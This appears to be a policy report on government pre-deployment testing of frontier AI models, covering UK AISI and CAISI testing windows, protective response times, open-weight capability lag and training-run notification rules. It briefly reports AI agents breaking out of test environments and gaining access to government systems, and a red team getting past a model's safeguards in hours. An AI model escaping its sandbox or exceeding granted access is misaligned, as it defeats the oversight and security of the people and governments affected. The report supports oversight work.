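# Pre-deployment model access as an early warning for governments

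## Early access to AI models and the warning it is meant to give

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, and even its developer has to test it to learn what else it can do. Some of these abilities worry governments, especially helping with cyber-attacks and with chemical or biological weapons. A few developers therefore give government institutes pre-deployment access, which lets officials test new models for dangerous abilities before release. These institutes include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

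Britain justified early access from the start as a way to guard against surprise. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the new institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The department expected progress in testing to "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". Whether early access can provide that warning depends partly on how long before launch the government learns of a risk. A minister who hears of a dangerous ability the day before launch can do very little about it.

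### The stages of a model's life

Before a model exists, its developer plans the training run, deciding how much data and computing power to use and setting aside the chips, often months ahead. A government could learn at this stage that a model is coming if the developer reported its plans in a training-run notification. The notification reveals the size of the run but very little about what the model will be able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used "scaling laws", the observed link between the computing power used in training and the capability that results, as a rough guide to which systems it should test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that this guide is imperfect and could miss other systems that pose risks.

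Training takes weeks or months. The developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. An institute could test a checkpoint long before release, and UK AISI has suggested doing this when a model in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks. However, the checkpoint may differ a good deal from the finished product.

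Much of the difference comes from further training, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools, work through long tasks and refuse dangerous requests. This training can increase the model's abilities, and it introduces many of the safeguards. Testers who receive only the safeguarded version may see the model refuse a task without learning whether it could do it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

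The company's staff can then use the model to write code or do research while outsiders still have no access. This period of internal use is the hardest for a government to observe. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on internal use and training among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It also points to recent incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. Testing that starts shortly before release comes too late to warn of harm that begins inside the company.

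Developers then release some models only to selected organisations. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide, according to The New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

General release, to any customer or to the public, comes last. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall it. In cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, a gap down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learns of a new cyber ability in a closed model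 should therefore expect open-weight models to have it about half a year later, if the gap holds. AISI lists software updates, new tools and newly discovered ways around the safeguards as reasons to test a model again after release.

A government could learn of a model at the start of this sequence, when the developer plans the training run, but usually does so near the end. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models. As a result, they normally first see a model when its developer offers it for testing, somewhere between further training and first release. Governments without such an arrangement are likely to hear of a new model when the public does. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing.

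### The two institutes

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. A minister told Parliament that it was concentrating on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

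UK AISI's tests cover four areas. Misuse testing measures how much a model helps people cause harm, chiefly through chemical, biological and cyber means. Other teams study a model's effects on individuals and society, its ability to act on its own in ways that might limit human oversight, and the strength of its safeguards. The institute had two dozen researchers in early 2024, by its own count (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times.

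CAISI has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted that this removed "safety" from the title. In autumn 2026 it took the name that heads NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre signed its 2026 agreements with developers as CAISI, and this report uses that name for all three periods. It has always been part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department.

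CAISI's tests are narrower than the British ones. They concentrate on what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It also examines foreign systems for security holes and hidden malicious behaviour, but it may get no access to those systems before the public does. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published an assessment of it. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

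Neither institute can by itself stop a launch. Under its founding paper, the British institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Three years later, the Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among its ten gaps, and added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, but note that it depends on the companies' goodwill for access to models. In October 2026 the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

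CAISI is in much the same position. It works through voluntary agreements, the first of which date from 2024, and NIST's description of its duties includes no authority over releases. The White House's framework for testing frontier models, finalised in August 2026, is also voluntary. It was still unpublished the following month, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Both institutes are limited to investigating models and reporting what they find.

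### What makes a signal an early warning

A finding works as an early warning if it arrives in time, is accurate enough to act on, and reaches someone who can act. Meeting one of these conditions makes the others harder to meet.

The clearest trade-off is between how early a warning comes and how accurate it is. Notice of a training run could come months before release, but it gives governments almost no information about what the model will do. Testing the finished model provides far more information, but much later. Testing a checkpoint, a version saved during training, falls between the two, though the model may change afterwards.

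A false alarm may delay a useful product or send officials chasing a threat that does not exist, and after a few of these they will stop listening. Missing a real danger is worse because it falsely reassures the government. UK AISI acknowledges that it is a long way from being able to claim that its tests draw out the most a determined user could get from a model, and that its quick automated tests give low confidence on this point. A clean result therefore means only that the testers found nothing in the time they had. Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities, for instance when testers tune it on the same tasks they then use to score it. The possibility of both kinds of error is one reason UK AISI has never offered to certify a model. techUK (2024), a trade association, described the institute's evaluations as early warning signs of potential harm that do not label a model "safe"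 or "unsafe".

The last condition depends on who receives the finding. Often it is the developer, who can repair a safeguard or restrict or postpone the release. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's red team (staff who attack a model to find its weak points) got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team usually passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This improves the product but does not by itself prepare the country, since the people who would have to protect hospitals, power grids or government networks may never hear of the problem.

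Both governments have recently moved their testers closer to the centre of power. UK AISI now sits in the Cabinet Office, and the same reorganisation set up an AI taskforce in the new office that serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the US administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials, after what one official described as coordination problems with the Commerce Department. With fewer layers of management, a warning should reach leaders faster, but political staff also get an earlier chance to soften it. ABC News reported that critics feared CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought the move might bring CAISI more prominence and money. CAISI had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely some AI systems performed,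 so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether warnings had been softened. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

### Testing window, usable warning and response time

The testing window is the number of days from when an institute can first run a model to the model's first release outside the developer. A promise of access does not start the count. If there is a restricted release, the window ends then, because people outside the company can use the model's capabilities from that day. Any further wait before general release may be valuable, but it does not count toward the window.

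Testing and reporting use up part of the window. The usable warning is the remainder:

usable warning = testing window − testing days − reporting days

If testers pass on one alarming result while other tests continue, the warning time for that result is the number of days from when it reaches someone able to act until the launch. A negative number means that the result arrived after the launch.

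The remainder shrinks quickly, according to rough figures from UK AISI. A light round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If that round turns up something surprising, the institute adds one to two weeks of manual tests. For the most serious cases it adds full expert testing, which can take several weeks. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. The table applies these times to a thirty-day window, the period that appears in the US framework of 2026. For the two longer cases it assumes three days for the light round, four days for reporting and three weeks for full expert testing.

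| How far testing goes | Testing and reporting | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|
| Light automated round only | 7 to 14 days | 16 to 23 days |
| Light round, then manual tests | 14 to 21 days | 9 to 16 days |
| Both, then full expert testing | 35 to 42 days | None; findings come 5 to 12 days after release |

More worrying early results lead to longer testing, which leaves fewer days to respond. An institute can reduce this delay by reporting before it is sure, but it will then raise more false alarms.

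The usable warning is compared with the response time, which is the number of days a government needs to carry out a protective measure once it has been warned. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that what kept her awake was "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments". Officials can check this concern by measuring both periods in days and seeing whether the usable warning is longer than the response time.

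The same period of early access to a model may be long enough for one government measure and too short for another. Officials can telephone the operators of essential services within hours, but finding and repairing weaknesses in government computers takes longer. The Cabinet Office reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that two British pilot programmes using frontier AI for this purpose helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Work on that scale is hard to fit into the nine to sixteen days that remain after manual testing, and new legislation takes longer still. A government therefore has to know its own response times before it can say whether a period of access is long enough.

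## Decide how much warning the government needs

A government can work out its response times by listing the measures it would take after an alarming test result and finding out how many days each takes. For a model that helps with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, the list would probably include patching widely used software, warning banks and utilities, issuing public guidance, preparing a ministerial decision, and tightening checks on synthetic DNA orders.

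### How long protective measures take

Patching, which means installing an update that closes a security flaw, is the best documented of these measures. The US telecoms company Verizon tracks it in a yearly report on data breaches. The 13,000 organisations in the 2026 edition took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already in use by attackers, so the median presumably leaves out many flaws that were not fully fixed. CISO Platform noted from the same report that even in strong security programmes, 60% to 70% of the listed flaws are still open after seven days. These figures cover organisations of all kinds, and a power company that cannot easily shut down its control systems for an update may well take longer.

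Governments have sped up patching where they concentrated on it. In the UK public sector, the median time to fix critical weaknesses in internet domains fell from about 50 days to eight, and the median for other flaws fell from 53 days to 32, The Record reported. The United States is aiming for much shorter times. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first. Agencies get three days to fix a flaw if the system is exposed to the internet and attackers can automate the attack, can take control of the system, and are already using the flaw. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reported that agencies had 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group. Even so, Tod Beardsley, who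 once ran CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

All these patching times leave out the earlier steps of finding the flaws and writing the fixes. A test can show that a model is good at finding security flaws without showing which flaws attackers will find with it, so somebody has to find those flaws first. A restricted release can provide time for this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* described software makers using models such as Mythos Preview to repair their products while the public had no access to the models. Publishing the fixes then creates a new danger. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that open-weight models can turn a published fix into a working attack before users receive the update.

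Patching may also slow down when many flaws are disclosed at once. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that strained cyber incident responders. Verizon collected its data before AI-assisted flaw-hunting became common, so a government should treat 43 days as a figure from a calmer period.

Warnings and guidance take less time. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. Eight days later, two British ministers told business leaders in an open letter that AI was taking over hacking work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published advice for senior leaders 16 days after the announcement (NCSC NZ 2026, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*) and fuller guidance for the staff who defend networks after 72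 days. After 24 days, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of security updates, according to SQ Magazine.

These intervals are measured from a public announcement, so the real response times could be longer if the agencies started drafting before it. Sending a letter is also only the start of the work. When Natalie Black of the British communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services about frontier AI, she asked them to follow the cyber centre's advice and said Ofcom would be in touch to check their progress.

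Governments rarely publish how long ministerial decisions take. The April letter carried the names of ministers from two departments, so eight days is a rough guide for a joint statement. A decision with legal force would probably take longer. A ministry can estimate its own decision time by timing an exercise.

Changing the rules on DNA orders is by far the slowest measure on the list. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening DNA orders. Agencies that fund research then had another 180 days to make the framework a condition of their grants. The checks could therefore take almost a year to apply, and they would cover only buyers with federal money.

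### Two clocks

A government can compare these times with two deadlines. The release clock runs until the model is first released outside its developer. After that, the developer of a closed model can still watch for misuse and block accounts. The open-weight clock runs until comparable ability appears in a model that anyone can download and alter. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model and run it where nobody can monitor them.

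The relevant deadline, a model's release or the publication of open weights, depends on the measure. A decision to restrict or postpone a launch is useful only before release. Patching hospital computers is still worthwhile afterwards, although attackers who get round the closed model's safeguards may strike before the work is finished. If a developer publishes a frontier model's weights at launch, both deadlines fall on the same day. The gap between release and open weights can also be very short. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

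### How far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks

The best government estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability is four to seven months, from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The institute gave open and closed models the same tests, found the closed model that each open one matched, and counted the months between their releases. The earlier figure of six to ten months covered open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

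The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, at four levels from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, did about as well at all four levels as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

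The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish on its own. The range the institute described in detail has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also lack active defenders, so success on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

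The true lag could be shorter than the estimate, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and a determined attacker would. The institute also warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July suggested that they had not yet matched it. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of the 32-step attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

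AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, found that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November, and Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model from June. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

Other measurements give different numbers because they test different things:

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
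|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 64 days when its weights came out |
| Singapore Consensus, August 2026 | Common benchmarks | 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability |

The Epoch figure comes from a research group that tracks AI progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the underlying scores rest on only a few tests. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and Amazon's new open-weight model was 175, so the lag depends heavily on which company publishes next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the widest range because it covers many abilities.

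None of these estimates covers biological weapons, and UK AISI says its cyber result cannot be applied to other abilities. For cyber, a cautious planner would use four months.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the two clocks an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which a society knows what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner thinks this cannot work for long. The first model with a dangerous ability may be very expensive to train, but the cost of copying that ability falls quickly. A government trying to contain it would have to watch more and more people,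 and its efforts would become less effective.

Toner would use the time to strengthen defences. Her examples include training the operators of essential services, building the newest models into defensive software, planning for recovery after a major attack, and stockpiling protective equipment for an outbreak. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in cyber or biological security. She also says the buffer could be lengthened if developers delayed open releases and researchers got better at forecasting dangerous abilities. Pre-deployment access helps with forecasting. UK AISI counts the lag from a closed model's release, so a government that learns of an ability during pre-deployment testing also gains the time left before release.

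*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or who has it. A society can make harmful use harder, stop an attack from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. To counter attacks on infrastructure, for example, it can pursue cyber-terrorists across borders, use AI to find and patch flaws, and give hospitals backup power. Backup power that is already installed helps even if the warning comes too late for patching.

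Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They stress that knowing about a danger is not enough. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Early testing speeds up only the risk assessment. People across government and industry still have to agree on what to do, institutions need money and skilled staff, and some responses require several countries to cooperate.

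Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes open-weight models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Several dangers could also arrive at once. The recent figures partly support her worry. The lag on cyber tasks shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the median time to patch a flaw grew by 11 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

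Some readers of Toner's essay asked why governments should not slow AI development instead, since people cannot adapt at an exponential pace. Slowing down would lengthen every buffer, but it requires developers and countries to agree. Stricter control also has serious downsides. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and worked as well as it did partly because weapons need enriched uranium. Once an AI model's weights are public, it has no ingredient that is as easy to guard.

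According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open release can help defenders by giving models to people who can build local defences, but it lowers the overall risk only if those defences spread faster than attackers gain new abilities. The same model may therefore be tolerable in a well-prepared country and dangerous in a less prepared one.

The argument for adaptation is more convincing for cyber-attacks, where many protective measures take weeks and the lag is several months, than for biological weapons, where a new rule can take a year and the lag is unknown. Toner does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because the buffer concerns the spread of a tool to people who misuse it.

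### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that testing takes 14 days and reporting takes four. Proposals in Washington for the US testing period include windows of 14, 30 and 90 days. With a 14-day window, ministers would hear the result four days after launch. A 30-day window would give them 12 days' warning before launch, and a 90-day window would give them 72.

The next table compares these remainders with the response times above.

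| Measure | Days needed | 14-day window (−4 left) | 30-day window (12 left) | 90-day window (72 left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' open letter | 8 | Too late | In time | In time |
| Fixing domain weaknesses, UK public sector | 8 | Too late | In time | In time |
| First New Zealand guidance | 16 | Too late | Too late | In time |
| UK "patch wave" advice | 24 | Too late | Too late | In time |
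| Fixing other flaws, UK public sector | 32 | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Full patching, median organisation | 43 | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Fuller New Zealand guidance | 72 | Too late | Too late | In time, with no days to spare |
| Faster patching deadlines for US agencies | 180 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| DNA screening as a condition of grants | 360 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

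A thirty-day window is thus enough for a warning letter and the quickest repairs, if the fixes already exist. General patching before release needs something closer to ninety days. The answer also depends on how long the testing takes:

| Testing time (plus 4 days of reporting) | 14-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 | 19 | 79 |
| 14 days | −4 | 12 | 72 |
| 28 days | −18 | −2 | 58 |
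| 42 days | −32 | −16 | 44 |

If testing takes one week instead of two, 19 days of the thirty-day window remain, enough to publish first guidance as quickly as New Zealand did. If testing takes four weeks, no time remains. With a ninety-day window, testing can take six weeks and still leave 44 days, one more than the median patching time.

The open-weight clock allows much more time. Counting a month as 30 days, a lag of four to seven months adds 120 to 210 days to each remainder. The total is 116 to 206 days for the 14-day window, 132 to 222 for the 30-day window and 192 to 282 for the 90-day window. Ordinary patching fits in every case. The 180-day move to faster patching is certain to fit only with the 90-day window. With the 30-day window, it fits only if the lag is at least 168 days, about five and a half months. The DNA rule does not fit in any of them, even assuming the same lag as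 for cyber. A government that wants such a rule in time has to start work on it before any test gives a warning.

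## Get notice when a large training run begins

The earliest notice a developer can give of a new model is a training-run notification, which it can send when it plans a large run or has just begun one.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a run's total computation before it starts, since they have to set aside the chips by then. The run, further training and launch preparations follow, so a notice can arrive months before an institute has a finished model to test.

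### From computation to days

Developers measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Anyone who knows that total and the hardware can work out roughly how long the run will take:

days = total FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros) on 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, meaning the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second together. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations per day, and the run takes about 145 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips takes about 29 days.

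The number of chips matters as much as the size of the run:

| Total computation | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 723 days | 145 days | 29 days |

A developer that buys five times as many chips can therefore train a model five times as large in the same amount of time, so no one gets more warning. Faster chips have the same effect.

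The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of total computation. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, which would turn 145 days into anything from 101 to 188. It also offers a second method that officials can use as a check. For many large language models, total FLOP is about six times the number of parameters (weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 83 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer reports those two figures and a much smaller total, officials should ask for an explanation.

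The notice period also includes the time from the end of training to release. The developer controls this interval and can shorten it under commercial pressure, so an official should ask for the planned release date and count only on the time the developer has promised. If the developer promises thirty days for government tests after training, notice on the first day of training comes 175 days before release for the 145-day run and 59 days before release for the 29-day run.

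Notice of 59 days is longer than the 43 days cited above for the median organisation to patch a flaw, and 175 days is just short of the 180 that US agencies had to prepare for faster patching. But this notice doesn't show what the model can do, so officials can start only work that will be useful in any case, such as drafting rules on DNA orders, speeding up patching in general, and getting security clearances for testers.

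### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The United States collected reports of this kind for about a year. In Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to require them from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. Companies had to report current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests (Federal Register, 2023).

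The order provisionally set the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the duty applied, at 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower. A specialised biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size, and the lower threshold gave the government some chance of being notified about one.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The reporting threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, the same as the peak of the 100,000 chips in the worked example. A developer needs the machines before it can start the run, so a report on a new cluster may come earlier than any notice of training. But a government can't tell from that report what the owner will train there or when.

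On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). By the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies would send the department a list of any runs above 10²⁶ FLOP that were under way or planned within six months. The department would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

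How much warning this would have given depends on where a run fell in the reporting calendar. In the best case, a company would have reported on 15 April that it planned to start a run on 15 October, 183 days later. With 145 days of training and 30 of testing, the government would have had 358 days before release, almost the full 360 that the conditions on DNA orders could take. But a company that decided on a run just after the April deadline and started it on 17 April could have waited until 15 July to report it, 89 days into the run. A 29-day run would have been over for two months by then, and the answers to the department's questions could have taken another month. A quarterly calendar works for long runs that companies plan well ahead, but for short runs a government needs a duty to report before the start.

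The rule never took effect. It was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to its entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025. Commerce had written the rule to carry out that order, so the revocation removed the instruction it was based on.

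Even without the revocation, the system might not have survived a court challenge. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about the industries that supply national defence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) notes that governments had previously used this power only for limited surveys of defence industries. Requiring a complex set of reports with no end date would have stretched it much further. A government that wants a lasting reporting duty would do better to ask the legislature for one.

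President Trump's June 2026 order did not restore the duty. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licensing or preclearance.

### The European duty to notify

The European Union requires the kind of notice that the United States gave up, and its threshold is a tenth of the American one. The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives this wording as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that month's amendments to the Act.

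The phrase "becomes known that it will be met" means the duty to notify can arise at the planning stage, before training ends. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate the total training compute before the main run and notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is under the threshold, the developer should keep tracking the compute it uses and notify when it sees that the model will cross the threshold. A developer that made its estimate on the first day of the 145-day run and used the whole two weeks would still give notice 131 days before training ended.

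The two-week reporting deadline is too long for smaller runs. On 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP lasts about three days, so a developer that made its estimate on the day training began could lawfully report the run after it had finished. The guidelines are also not binding. They set out how the Commission reads the Act and will enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

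The duty applies to companies outside the EU if they put the model on the European market. It may not cover a model that a company trains purely for its own research. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example where the model runs a process essential to a service for customers.

A developer may argue in its notification that a model over the threshold carries no systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. While the Commission considers the argument, the developer must comply with the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Promising good safeguards is not enough, because the Commission treats safeguards as managing the risk rather than showing that there is none.

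The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and access to models and, as a last resort, have a model recalled. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

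The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff for this large task when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An unreported run is also hard to detect from outside. If the Commission finds a model that a developer should have reported, it can itself classify the model and fine the developer, but by then it is too late for an early warning.

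The European duty is of limited use to other governments. Article 52 makes the Commission the only recipient of the notice, and the Commission must keep the developers' data confidential. It must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but the Act sets no deadline for adding a new model. An institute in London or Washington would have to ask the developer for a copy of the notice.

### California's reports before release

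California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies at a later stage. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report serious safety incidents.

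None of these duties begins with a training run. The public report may give no usable warning, because a developer could post it on the morning of a launch and it would still come before the launch. The risk assessments are more promising. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. Internal use often comes before release, so the summary could arrive early. But it goes to a state emergency agency, where somebody would have to recognise its importance and pass it on to the people who test models or defend networks.

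| Measure | What has to be reported | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for mainly biological data); large clusters | On an ongoing basis | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department proposal | Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and large clusters, current or planned within six months | Every quarter | Lost its basis when the order went |
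| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | New frontier models; catastrophic risks from internal use | Public report before release; no link to the start of training | In force |

### What to ask for in a notice

A notice that satisfies EU law can be very short and need not include a start date or a release date. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should give the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how it arrived at the estimate. If it worked from its hardware, the description should include the number of chips and the expected duration, so the recipient can estimate when training will end. A developer that worked from the model's design would instead give the number of parameters and training tokens,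 which don't tell the recipient how long the run will take.

An institute that negotiates its own notice should therefore ask for more:

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Planned total computation and method of estimate | Comparing the run with earlier models |
| Number and type of chips, expected utilisation | Calculating the length of the run independently |
| Start date and expected end | Booking testers and computing power |
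| Share of biological data in training | Deciding whether to bring in biosecurity experts |
| Forecast scores on standard tests | Choosing which dangerous abilities to test for first |
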